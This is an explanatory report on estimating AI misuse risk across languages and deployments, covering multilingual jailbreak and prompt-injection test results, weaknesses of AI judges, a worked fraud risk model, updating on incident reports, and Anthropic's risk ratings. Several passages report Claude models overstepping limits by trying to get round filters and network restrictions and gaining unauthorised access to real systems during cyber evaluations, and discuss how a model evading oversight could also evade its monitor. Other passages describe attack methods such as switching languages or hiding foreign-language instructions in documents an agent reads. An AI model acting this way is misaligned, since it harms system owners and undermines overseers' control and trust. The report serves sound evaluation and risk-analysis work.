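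The test set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts at jailbreaking or prompt injection, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some were harmless requests. The partners produced more than 6,000 new translations in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. People fluent in the language then made their own judgement, which took precedence.

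On average, 85.1% of Model A's responses and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. In every language, the acceptable rate was above 80% for Model A and above 60% for Model B, and within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, including widely used ones such as Japanese and Mandarin.

The differences between kinds of harm matter more for a risk estimate. Both models were best at refusing to help violate intellectual property and worst at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Contrary to the general pattern, English did worse than other languages on privacy. It scored about 8 points below the best language for Model A and 14 below for Model B.

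The French results show why an overall score isn't enough. Across all the tasks, the average gap between French and English was about one point. But both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions, and 8 to 10 points better in English on prompt injection. A developer launching a French agent that reads web pages would care mainly about prompt injection, where the average greatly understates the gap. The type of attack mattered even more than the language. In French, both models resisted over 90% of attacks that disguised forbidden words, but only 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer.

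South Korea's institute found 98 cases in which a jailbreak prompt succeeded only in Korean and 29 in which it succeeded only in English. The paired test gives a z of 6.1, which is again somewhat too high if the counts combine both models.

Some of the apparent safety came from poor language skills. Canada's team marked many Telugu responses as harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, and the same may have happened with Farsi in the later exercise on agents. An estimate that relies on poor language skills needs a new test whenever the developer updates the model.

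The models also often replied in a different language from the prompt. In English, one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts. A "Telugu" score may therefore measure English replies to Telugu prompts, which wouldn't help a fraudster whose victims read only Telugu.

Translation and local law changed some of the tests. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. A Cantonese prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada, where the annotator was working. Canada's team also tested Cantonese and Farsi without the jailbreak prompts. Models did worst on jailbreaks, so leaving them out would make those languages look safer in a simple average.

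Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests themselves to see whether the inference environment (the machines and software that run the model) changed the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Neither that statement nor the full report compares the reruns with Singapore's results, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

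The figures in Japan's chapter are a hint that the same model may behave differently on different machines. They appear to come from Japan's own run, in which 63.7% of the attacks on one model succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. The first model resisted about 36% of the Japanese attacks, while the weakest score in this category in the main results was about 50%. The machines might explain the difference, but so might the grading, since Japan seems to have used automated grading and the main results use human verdicts. A developer that plans to serve a new region from a different data centre should rerun a sample of prompts there to check whether the model behaves the same way.

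### Where the AI judge failed

The judge's disagreement with human annotators varied a lot between languages.

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |

These rates may not all measure the same thing. France's chapter reports 3% disagreement about whether responses were acceptable and 8% about whether they were refusals on two of the datasets.

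Most often, the judge passed a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice. In one French test, a model said it couldn't reveal a password but that it wasn't "Delta012", which was the password. The judge marked the attack as failed. In Farsi, the judge tended to miss refusals that came in the middle of a response. It also rejected a story about a man with an Afghan name who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but accepted the English version, whose hero had a Western name.

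In results published by Japan's institute, annotators found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese responses unacceptable. The judge flagged 41 of these and no others, missing 40. Relying on the judge alone would have given an unsafe rate of 10% instead of 20%.

An analyst who knows how often a judge errs can correct for it:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

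Here the false-alarm rate is zero and the detection rate is 41/81, or 51%, so the formula corrects 10% back to 20%. But a detection rate measured on one model can give the wrong correction for another. For the second model, the judge caught only 11 of 30 unacceptable responses, or 37%. Applying the first model's detection rate to the second would give a corrected estimate of 5.4%, while the annotators' figure was 7.5%.

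The same problem can reverse a comparison between languages. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe in both English and a new language, and the judge catches 90% of them in English but 50% in the new language. The measured unsafe rates will be 9% and 5%, so the new language will look safer. An analyst needs human verdicts on a sample from each language before comparing automated scores.

Those verdicts should also be blind. In the joint exercise, annotators could see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided. Seeing the judge's decision may have made some of them more likely to agree with it, in which case the true disagreement was larger. The published results also come from a single run per language, often with few annotators, so small differences between languages deserve little weight.

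### Weapons, cyberattacks and newer models

The two models in the exercise date from 2024, so their exact scores shouldn't go into an estimate for a current system, but the same kinds of failure are worth testing for. Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026) applies similar lessons to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and to serious cyberattacks. It offers advice and reports no new measurements.

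Its most useful recommendation is to test the model and the finished product separately. Safety outside English could fail because the model's own training is weaker, because the filters around it miss harmful content, or both. Suppose a model complies with 25% of fraud requests in English and the filters miss 20% of those, so 5% get through. In the new language, the model complies with 30% and the filters miss 50% of those, so 15% get through. Testing only the product would reveal the 15% rate but not its cause. Testing the model as well would show that the filters account for most of the increase, so the developer should fix them first.

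The Forum also wants testers to measure how much the model helps an attacker, not just whether it refuses. This requires a baseline of what an attacker could learn without the model in the same language. If good technical guides exist online in English but not in the new language, the same answer from the model helps an attacker more in that language. Some technical knowledge is available mainly in languages other than English, so testing only in English may understate what a model can find. Local conditions also affect severity, since instructions of little use in a country with strict controls on biological materials could be dangerous in one without them.

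Attackers can also exploit language by translating a forbidden request into a language with weak safeguards, mixing languages in one prompt, writing a language in a different script, or hiding foreign-language instructions in a document that an agent will read. Cultural references can disguise a request even when the translation is perfect. The brief recommends that native speakers try these attacks in combination, because a model that withstands each one separately may still fail against several at once.

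No developer can test all of the world's 7,000 or so languages in depth. The Frontier Model Forum suggests three tiers, with full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum level of safety for the rest. But attackers can choose a language from the lowest tier. The Forum partly addresses this by recommending wider language coverage in jailbreak tests than in tests of ordinary use. That seems like the right priority, although no one can check the "minimum level" until it has a number.

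Tests for weapons risks have practical problems that fraud tests mostly avoid. The weapons tests need people who know both the language and the science, and export controls may limit who can read the prompts. Sending dangerous technical questions to an ordinary translation service could leak them. An old English-language benchmark may also stay contaminated after translation, because a model that saw the English answers in training may recognise the questions in another language.

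Public evidence on current frontier models is thinner and mostly concerns capability. LILT's *Multilingual Evaluation Surface* reports results for coding agents on translated versions of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Averaged across ten languages, with five trials per task, Claude Opus 5 passed 73.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%. LILT sells translation and multilingual AI services, so it has an interest in showing that languages matter. The averages still suggest that the best models can do demanding work outside English, so it would be unwise to rely on the kind of incompetence that protected Telugu users in the joint exercise. They don't measure safeguards, and an average across ten languages can't show whether performance is much worse in one of them.

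Adding tools may matter as much as adding a language. UK AISI notes that the models in the Network's later exercise on agents had lower safety scores than those in its conversational tests. The tasks and models differed, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Still, a developer turning a chatbot into an agent shouldn't assume the chatbot's safety score applies to the agent.

### Reweighting an average

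When only the mix of users changes, the analyst may not need new tests. Reweighting recalculates the average from results the analyst already has:

new average = Σ (new share of each group × rate in that group)

Suppose 5% of a system's responses are unsafe in one language and 15% in another. With 95% of traffic in the first language and 5% in the second, the average is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 15%, or 5.5%. If the product spreads and the split becomes 60/40, the average rises to 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 15%, or 9%. The unsafe rate in each language is unchanged, but a larger share of traffic is now in the language with the higher rate.

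Reweighting works only if someone has tested every group. Suppose the new split is 60% in the first language, 30% in the second and 10% in a third that nobody has tested. The tested languages contribute 7.5 percentage points to the average. The third could add anything from 0 to 10, so the average lies between 7.5% and 17.5%. Filling the gap with the average of the tested languages would give a single figure, but it would assume, without test evidence, that the third language gives similar results.

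Behaviour within each group must also stay the same. The 15% might come from a few emigrants in the original market who wrote formal, simple requests. People in the new region may use slang or ask for different things. The joint exercise, for instance, used formal Farsi prompts, which differ substantially from the informal language people might use with a chatbot. If requests differ in ways that affect safety, the analyst needs smaller groups, such as one for each combination of language and kind of request, and therefore more data.

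The uncertainty changes along with the average. If the 5% comes from 1,000 prompts and the 15% from 100, their standard errors are 0.7 and 3.6 points. The error of a reweighted average is:

SE = √Σ (share² × SE of the group²)

That is 0.7 points with the 95/5 split and rises to 1.5 points with the 60/40 split, because much more of the average depends on the language with little testing. The 9% has a 95% interval of about 6% to 12%.

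Reweighting suits ordinary users better than attackers, because most people write in their own language but an attacker can use whichever language works. An attacker who discovers the weaker language has a 15% chance of success, however little other traffic uses it. If they try both languages and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.85, or 19%. The 9% average is far too low in either case.

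### When a result carries over

Reweighting addresses one case of a broader problem that Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who study causation, call transportability. In *External Validity* (2014), they work out when researchers can use an experiment in one population to draw conclusions about another. The analyst draws a diagram of what affects what, then marks each variable whose causes or distribution might differ between the two settings. The marked diagram shows whether the result carries over unchanged, carries over after a correction, or can't be used without new data.

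One of their examples is a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results a doctor wants to apply in New York, where people's ages differ. If age is the only relevant difference, the correction is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The asterisk marks the new city, y is the outcome and z is age. do(x) means that someone sets the treatment x deliberately, as in a trial, instead of observing who receives it. The formula weights the trial's result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population. This is the same calculation as the 60/40 split, with age in place of language.

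Another of their examples shows that reweighting can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and the skills merely reflect age. If the two cities have the same age distribution but people acquire language skills differently in each, the trial's result carries over unchanged, and reweighting it by language skill would introduce an error.

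A software company could easily make this mistake. Suppose speakers of the second language got unsafe responses 15% of the time only because most of them had an old version of the app with weaker filters. If everyone in the new region gets the current version, the true rate may be 5% in both languages, and the reweighted estimate of 9% would be too high. Language scores alone can't reveal this, so the company would need to find out why the languages differ, for example by testing both in the same version of the app.

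Transportability also helps with replacing one link in a risk chain. Raising the share of attempts that pass Model X's safeguards from 5% to 15% triples the estimated number of victims if the later links stay the same. Keeping them the same is correct only if the extra attempts that pass are as likely to succeed as the earlier ones.

Weakening safeguards often changes the mix of people who get past them, which changes the success rate at later steps. In an invented example, skilled fraudsters make 10% of attempts and find a victim for 11% of the frauds they complete, while everyone else does so for 1%. Their pass rates are 32% and 2%, or 5% overall. Suppose weaker safeguards raise these rates to 60% and 10%, or 15% overall. Skilled fraudsters then make up 40% of those who pass instead of 64%, so the share of completed frauds that find a victim falls from 7.4% to 5%. The number of victims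 roughly doubles, even though the overall pass rate triples.

The approach's weakness is that it depends on the diagram, and nobody knows every cause of unsafe behaviour in a language model or of fraud in a new country. Two careful analysts might draw different diagrams and disagree about whether a result carries over. But their disagreement would be about something specific, such as whether weak filters let in less skilled fraudsters, and they could collect data on it.

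### One model with two levels of safeguards

A deployment can change while the model stays the same. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are one model released with two levels of safeguards. A capability evaluation with the safeguards off should apply to both releases, but a safeguard test applies only to the release it was run on. Each release also needs its own estimate of who uses it and for what.

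The capability result carries over fully only if the releases differ in nothing except their filters and access rules. If one has also had extra refusal training, evaluators should rerun a sample of the capability tasks on both.

Suppose the developer of the invented Model X does something similar, keeping the ordinary edition and adding a second one with few filters, only for fraud investigators whose identity it has checked. In the second edition, 60% of attempts at misuse pass the safeguards, twelve times the share in the ordinary edition. But dishonest investigators make only 2,000 attempts a year. With the other factors unchanged, the estimate is 2,000 × 60% × 56% × 2%, or about 13 victims, compared with 560 for the ordinary edition.

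Nearly all of that protection comes from controlling access. If criminals bought or stole enough accounts to make 100,000 attempts, the estimate would rise to about 670 victims, more than for the ordinary edition. Testing how easily a stranger could get an account for the restricted edition would therefore be more useful than another test of its filters.

### Model X in its new region

The developer can now replace the factors for the second region. Fewer people will use Model X there, so the analyst expects 200,000 fraud attempts a year. Native speakers attack the product 200 times and succeed 30 times, a pass rate of 15%. The agent writes the local language less well and completes 45% of the simulated frauds. Banks in the region rarely check unusual payments, so 4% of completed frauds result in a victim, but people there have less money to lose.

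| Factor for Model X (invented) | Original market | New region |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud attempts in a year | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Share that pass the safeguards | 5% | 15% |
| Share of those that the agent completes | 56% | 45% |
| Share of those that defraud someone | 2% | 4% |
| Victims in a year | 560 | 540 |
| Average loss per victim | $1,000 | $300 |
| Total loss | $560,000 | $162,000 |
| Victims per 100,000 attempts | 56 | 270 |

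An attempt in the new region produces about 4.8 times as many victims. Weaker safeguards multiply the number by 3 and weaker local protections multiply it by 2, while the agent's poorer performance reduces it by a fifth.

The regional figures are uncertain. Thirty successes in 200 attacks give a 95% interval of about 10% to 20% for the pass rate, which alone puts the number of victims between 360 and 720. Language may not have caused the drop from 56% to 45%, since the first four evaluations of Model X differed by more than that. To find out, one team would have to run the same tasks in both languages with the same harness. If the agent's command of the language improved enough to raise its completion rate to 56%, the region would have about 670 victims.

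The ratio between the markets may be more reliable than either total, because some errors affect both. For example, if simulated victims are easier to fool than real ones to the same extent in both languages, both estimates will be too high, but the ratio of 4.8 won't change.

### Which measure should decide

Total dollar losses in the new region are less than a third of those in the original market. A developer that looked only at this total might launch with its current filters and spend its safety budget elsewhere.

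Total loss is a poor guide here because it is low for two reasons that have little to do with safety. First, the region is small. If more people adopted the product and attempts reached a million, the same rates would give 2,700 victims and $810,000 in losses, well above the original market's total. Second, the victims are poorer. Suppose a typical monthly income is $4,000 in the original market and $300 in the new region. An average victim then loses about a week's income in the original market and a month's in the new region. Measured in months of income, the regional loss is nearly four times the original.

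The number of additional victims seems the best starting point for deciding whether to launch, since it counts everyone equally, however poor they are. Launching would raise the total by 540, from 560 to 1,100. The developer should subtract anyone the same fraudsters would have cheated without Model X, then weigh the remaining victims against the benefits to honest users in the region.

Victims per attempt is more useful for deciding where to improve the safeguards. Cutting the region's pass rate from 15% to 5% would prevent about 360 frauds a year if the other factors stayed the same. The developer would have to cut the original market's pass rate from 5% to 1.8% to prevent as many there, which is probably harder because the easy improvements have likely been made already. A limit on victims per attempt would also stop a developer from leaving small markets poorly protected because their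 total number of victims is low.

Neither measure works for every harm. If one successful attack could cause an epidemic, the decision should be based on the probability of at least one success anywhere, because dividing by the number of attempts would obscure the danger.

The weaker safeguards found in the regional test could also raise the estimate for the original market. Fraudsters there can exploit them if Model X lets them write in the new language and ask for output in their own. If a fifth of their attempts switched to the new language, the average pass rate in the original market would rise from 5% to 7% and the estimate from 560 victims to 784, assuming the other factors stay the same. If Model X already accepted the new language before the launch, the original estimate may have been too low.

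## Updating the estimate from what happens after release

After the hypothetical Model X launches in the new region, its developer can compare the forecast of 540 victims a year with what happens. It can check the forecast of 200,000 fraud attempts against usage data, which show how many people use the product and for what. It can count completed harms using incident reports from victims, banks or the police. Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a fraud attempt that fooled nobody.

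These sources never give a full count, because many victims tell no one and some don't know that an AI agent deceived them. The analyst therefore needs a detection rate, the share of harms that the developer hears about.

### Updating on a quarter's reports

Suppose the developer believes it learns of 10% of victims. If the forecast is right, the developer should receive 54 reports a year, or 13.5 a quarter. In the first quarter it receives 30. If the forecast and the detection rate were both correct, 30 or more reports would arrive by chance in fewer than one quarter in 10,000, so at least one of the two is probably wrong.

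The gamma-Poisson model shows how far to move the estimate. A Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a period if they happen independently and at a steady average rate. A gamma distribution describes the analyst's uncertainty about that rate. Its shape, a, sets how firmly the analyst holds the forecast, and the update is simple:

new estimate = old estimate × (a + reports received) / (a + reports expected)

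A shape of 1 gives the forecast as much weight as one report. The resulting 95% range is wide, about 14 to 2,000 victims a year, which is appropriate because several factors behind the forecast were guesses. The new estimate is 540 × (1 + 30) / (1 + 13.5), or about 1,150 victims a year. An analyst who trusted the forecast more and chose a shape of 10 would get about 920.

The choice of detection rate matters more than the choice of shape:

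| Detection rate for Model X (invented) | Reports expected in a quarter | Estimate after 30 reports | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5 | 1,150 victims a year | 780 to 1,600 |
| 15% | 20.3 | 790 | 540 to 1,090 |
| 25% | 33.8 | 480 | 330 to 670 |

From the same 30 reports, estimated harm is about twice the forecast if the developer detects 10% of victims, and slightly below the forecast if the developer detects 25%. The intervals for 10% and 25% don't overlap, because each is calculated as if its detection rate were known.

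The reports are weak evidence about which detection rate is right. If the analyst had considered 10% and 25% equally likely, the 30 reports would raise the probability that the rate is 25% only to about 60%, and the average estimate would be about 750 victims. Reports from further quarters would have the same problem, because the number of reports depends on the number of victims multiplied by the share detected, so the analyst has to estimate the detection rate from other evidence.

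The Poisson model also assumes that reports are independent. If one criminal group caused 20 of the 30 reports, the intervals are too narrow, because the count depends heavily on whether that group was active.

### Measuring the detection rate

One way to estimate the detection rate is to compare two lists of victims. Suppose the region's banks have separately recorded 40 frauds involving Model X, and 6 of the victims also appear in the developer's 30 reports. The estimated detection rate is then 6 out of 40, or 15%, which gives the estimate of 790 victims in the table.

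This works only if victims on one list are no more likely than other victims to appear on the second. People who complain to their bank may also be more likely to complain to the developer. If so, the true detection rate is below 15% and there are more victims than estimated. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only six matches. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 7% (about 1,600 victims) to 29% (about 420 victims).

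To test its monitoring, the developer can have staff attempt known frauds and count how many the system flags. Real fraudsters take more care to avoid notice, so this will probably overstate the detection rate. Surveying a random sample of people in the region would avoid relying on complaints, but the sample would have to be large if few of them were victims.

Public incident databases are a poor substitute for these checks because they partly measure press coverage. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), covers a company's published risk assessment and has an AI-generated summary drawn from a news article. Anyone counting entries to track harm would count a document about risk as well as the events it discusses.

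### When few reports mean little

Suppose Model X had produced only three reports in its first quarter. With a detection rate of 10%, the estimate would fall from 540 victims a year to about 150. With a detection rate of 2%, three reports would be slightly more than expected, so the estimate would rise to about 580. If the developer could detect nothing, it would expect no reports and receive none, so the estimate would stay at 540.

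The Russian technology site iXBT describes a real case of zero detection at Anthropic in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons weren't working on platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models. The internal setting that disabled them also turned off logging, so the monitoring systems received none of the traffic. About 50,000 vetted contractors held 133 million conversations on these platforms. Anthropic hadn't considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

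After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic read 62 closely and found no clearly malicious use. This search is much better evidence than the eleven months without alerts, though its value depends on how many malicious conversations Sonnet 5 would have recognised. Anthropic also concluded that other problems it didn't know about were more likely. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

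### What a count of zero can support

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. So if nothing happens in 1,000 trials, the analyst can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 0.3% per trial. If the analyst would notice only some of the events, the bound becomes:

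upper bound ≈ 3 / (n × detection rate)

The rule works better on the 50,000 contractors than on their 133 million conversations, because conversations by the same contractor aren't independent. A person with no interest in weapons contributes thousands of harmless ones. Treating them as independent would give a bound of about one malicious conversation in 44 million. Zero malicious users among 50,000 contractors gives a bound of about one in 17,000, or one in 8,300 if the search would have caught only half of any malicious users. This bound applies to vetted people doing paid work, and members of the public might behave differently.

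For rare catastrophes, a zero count is almost uninformative. Ruling out Righetti's hypothetical 0.6% annual probability of a bioterrorist epidemic with the 3/n rule would take 500 years without one, under unchanged conditions. Someone who considered 0.6% and his baseline of 0.1% equally likely would, after ten years without such an epidemic, lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to 49%.

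In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about misalignment, where a model acts against what its developers or users intended. He thinks the absence of a disaster only modestly offsets the rise in risk as models become more capable. The arithmetic supports his view that this absence is weak evidence, but it doesn't establish that the underlying risk is rising. Showing that requires evidence from capability evaluations, safeguard tests and near misses.

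### Learning from near misses

Near misses are useful because they are more common than frauds with victims. The regional forecast for Model X implies about 3,375 completed frauds a quarter, of which 135 have a victim and 3,240 are near misses. If the developer detects 10% of each, it can expect to see about 324 near misses and 13.5 victims. The standard error of a Poisson count is its square root, so chance produces an error of about 6% in the first count and 27% in the second. An unexpected rise in fraud attempts, or a failure of the filters, will therefore show up sooner in the near misses.

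To estimate the number of victims from near misses, the analyst still has to know how often a completed fraud succeeds. If the region's banks stopped checking payments, the number of victims could double while the number of completed frauds stayed the same. The analyst also has to account for changes in usage and monitoring. If near misses double while use of the product triples, each use has become safer. A doubling that follows an improvement in monitoring may only reflect better detection.

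Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model on 24 July, reports near misses found through monitoring inside the company. The model occasionally tried to get round filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to access a service without permission. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (the model's outputs), about the same rate as for Claude Mythos 5. Even at this low rate, ten million completions could include almost 1,000 cases.

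The monitoring found no sandbagging, malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight. The card's summary gives the rate but not the number of completions, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the true rate. If the monitor had checked a million independent completions and could recognise 30% of serious cases, the bound would be one in 100,000. The 30% is the weakest assumption, because a model that was good at evading oversight would also be good at evading the monitor. The detection rate may therefore be lowest for the behaviour that matters most.

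Anthropic didn't think the near misses indicated significant risk, because Opus 5 had been trying to complete its users' tasks rather than pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic kept its overall rating for misalignment risk at "very low".

### Why Anthropic changed its misalignment rating

In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "Very low, but higher than for previous models". It kept essentially that rating in the Opus 5 card, arguing that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, didn't appear to have more concerning tendencies, and had shown no hidden abilities that would reduce confidence in the assessment. Three weeks later, the rating was "low".

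On 30 July, six days after the card came out, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. On 4 August, UK AISI reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic published the new rating in its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

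Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, explains that the company had become more uncertain "in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The summary doesn't list the disclosures, but the July incidents fit the description and almost certainly played a part. The August incident fits it too. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, says only that the rating "remains" low and refers to the August report. Someone who compared only the two Opus cards might conclude that the newer model had caused the change.

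The comparison is imperfect because the August report also covered Model 2, an unreleased system that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. In September, Anthropic cited only the cybersecurity incidents to explain the new rating, but iXBT mentions the rating right after the failure of the biological filters, which could give the impression that the failure caused it.

The incidents were partly failures of security. The models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, and in the July cases an error in an outside company's test environment had given them internet access. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which the company had described in earlier system cards. With hindsight, the near misses in the Opus 5 card deserved more weight, because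 they too involved a model overstepping its limits to finish a task, and breaking into a system harms its owner even if the model was only trying to finish its task.

Greater uncertainty can justify a higher rating even if the central estimate hasn't changed. If new evidence widened the uncertainty in Model X's original estimate from a factor of 5 to a factor of 10, the median would stay at 560 victims but the mean would rise from about 780 to about 1,120. It is unclear whether Anthropic reasoned this way. The Opus 5 card doesn't give a probability for "very low", so outsiders can't tell from the ratings whether the estimated risk rose by 10% or tenfold.

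Graded ratings also make clerical errors hard to spot. The summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 originally rated the risk "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on 25 June to match the body. Anyone working from an early copy would see the risk rating rise, fall and rise again, although the company had changed its assessment only once.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) explains that the company's alignment testing now includes scenarios modelled on real incidents, as well as longer tasks and impossible ones. These tests should catch repeats of known failures, but a good result is less reassuring about failures nobody has seen yet.

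### When conditions change during the count

An AI product can change substantially within a quarter. Suppose the developer of Model X installs better filters halfway through the quarter, and 22 of the 30 reports concern frauds from before the change and eight concern frauds from after it. Assuming 10% are detected, the estimate is about 1,600 victims a year with the old filters and 630 with the new ones. The combined estimate of 1,150 isn't accurate for either set of filters. But splitting the data makes each estimate less precise. The 95% interval for the new filters runs from about 290 to 1,100, so the developer can't yet be sure that the region is back near its forecast.

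The analyst can split the reports this way only if each one includes the date of the fraud, the model version and the safeguards in force. Reports often arrive weeks after the fraud, so an analyst who counted them by arrival date would mistake some failures of the old filters for failures of the new ones.

Fraudsters also respond to the change. If they learn which messages attract attention and the detection rate falls to 5%, the eight later reports imply about 1,110 victims a year instead of 630. The filters would then have reduced fraud much less than the drop in reports suggests. The developer should measure the detection rate again after every major change to its safeguards, ideally using evidence that fraudsters can't easily influence, such as refunds recorded by banks.

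Old data can still help if the analyst gives them less weight. After the first quarter, the estimate of 1,150 has a shape of 31, so it counts as much as 31 reports. If 15 reports arrive in the next quarter and the detection rate is still 10%, the estimate falls to about 890. An analyst who thought the first quarter had become a poor guide might first reduce the shape to 5, which would lower the new estimate to about 680. No formula determines how far to reduce the shape, so the analyst should show the estimate for several values.

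### Who can check the update

Developers hold most of the data these calculations need, including usage volume, alerts, complaints and the results of internal searches. Outsiders usually see only the incidents that a developer, victim or journalist makes public. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review its August report. According to iXBT, Anthropic published the review's criticism that the report left out the most informative incident, and called that criticism fair.

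Publication also takes time, so a rating may not reflect everything the developer knew on the day it was published. The August report covers events up to 15 July, and thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay matters more now than it would have a year ago.

Outside review helps less when the reviewers see only the developer's account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the August rating, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it required no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers with only the report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover incidents it omits or measure how many the monitoring missed. Even the METR staff now working inside Anthropic can't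 see customer data, which would contain much of the evidence of misuse by customers.

Developers could publish more without exposing customers. An outsider could repeat the update for a product like Model X, and try a different detection rate, if the developer published the number of reports, the amount of use, the dates of safeguard changes and the method used to estimate the detection rate.

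## Deciding when to reassess and recording what changed

The developer of the hypothetical Model X knew to revisit its regional estimate because it received 30 fraud reports when it expected 13.5. Most changes are harder to notice. A product team raises the agent's token budget, a bank drops a payment check, or users start writing in a language nobody tested, and the old estimate stays on file as if it still applied. To guard against this, the analyst can record the conditions that would invalidate an estimate when making it. Each condition becomes a reassessment trigger, an event that requires someone to reopen the estimate.

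The analyst should list the changes that would require a reassessment at the start, because the people who decide later will usually know which answer is convenient. Once a company has announced a launch date, its staff can find a reason to call almost any change minor. At the start, the analyst also remembers which factors were measured and which were guesses, and may have forgotten a year later.

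### Deriving triggers from the estimate

Suppose the developer of Model X won't accept more than a 10% chance that fraudsters cheat over 2,000 people a year in its original market. The estimate there is 560 victims, and it could be wrong by a factor of 5. If the errors are lognormal and the factor describes a 95% range, the chance of more than 2,000 victims is about 6%. It reaches 10% when the central estimate rises to:

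2,000 / exp(1.28 × ln 5 / 1.96) ≈ 700

In a normal distribution, 10% of values lie more than 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Since 700 is 25% more than 560, any one factor in the risk chain can rise by 25% before the developer has to act.

| Factor for Model X (invented) | Value in the estimate | Value that brings the estimate to 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud attempts in a year | 1,000,000 | 1,250,000 |
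| Share that pass the safeguards | 5% | 6.25% |
| Share of those that the agent completes | 56% | 70% |
| Share of those that defraud someone | 2% | 2.5% |

Factors can rise together, so a separate limit on each one isn't enough. If the first three each rose by 10%, none would reach its limit, but the estimate would be 745. The analyst therefore has to recalculate the estimate whenever any factor changes.

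Reviewers should also compare current values with the original ones, not the latest revision. If attempts grew by 5% a quarter, no single quarter's increase would look alarming, but after five quarters attempts would be 28% above the original forecast.

Some conditions have no numerical threshold. The estimate for Model X assumes that the filters run on every platform and that nobody has published a harness that makes the agent much better at fraud. Someone has to check these assumptions on a schedule, because usage figures won't show when they stop being true.

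### What the EU Code requires

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has detailed rules on updating. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

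That chapter applies to the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A few hundred frauds a year would probably fall outside the chapter, but its rules are still a useful template for Model X.

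Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

The justification must include a safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to allow for improvements in the model after testing, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. The measure gives no number or formula for the margin. The 10% rule for Model X is one way to set it, and another company might reasonably choose 1%.

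Measure 7.6 requires an update when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will.
- Its use, or the products built on it, have changed materially, or will.
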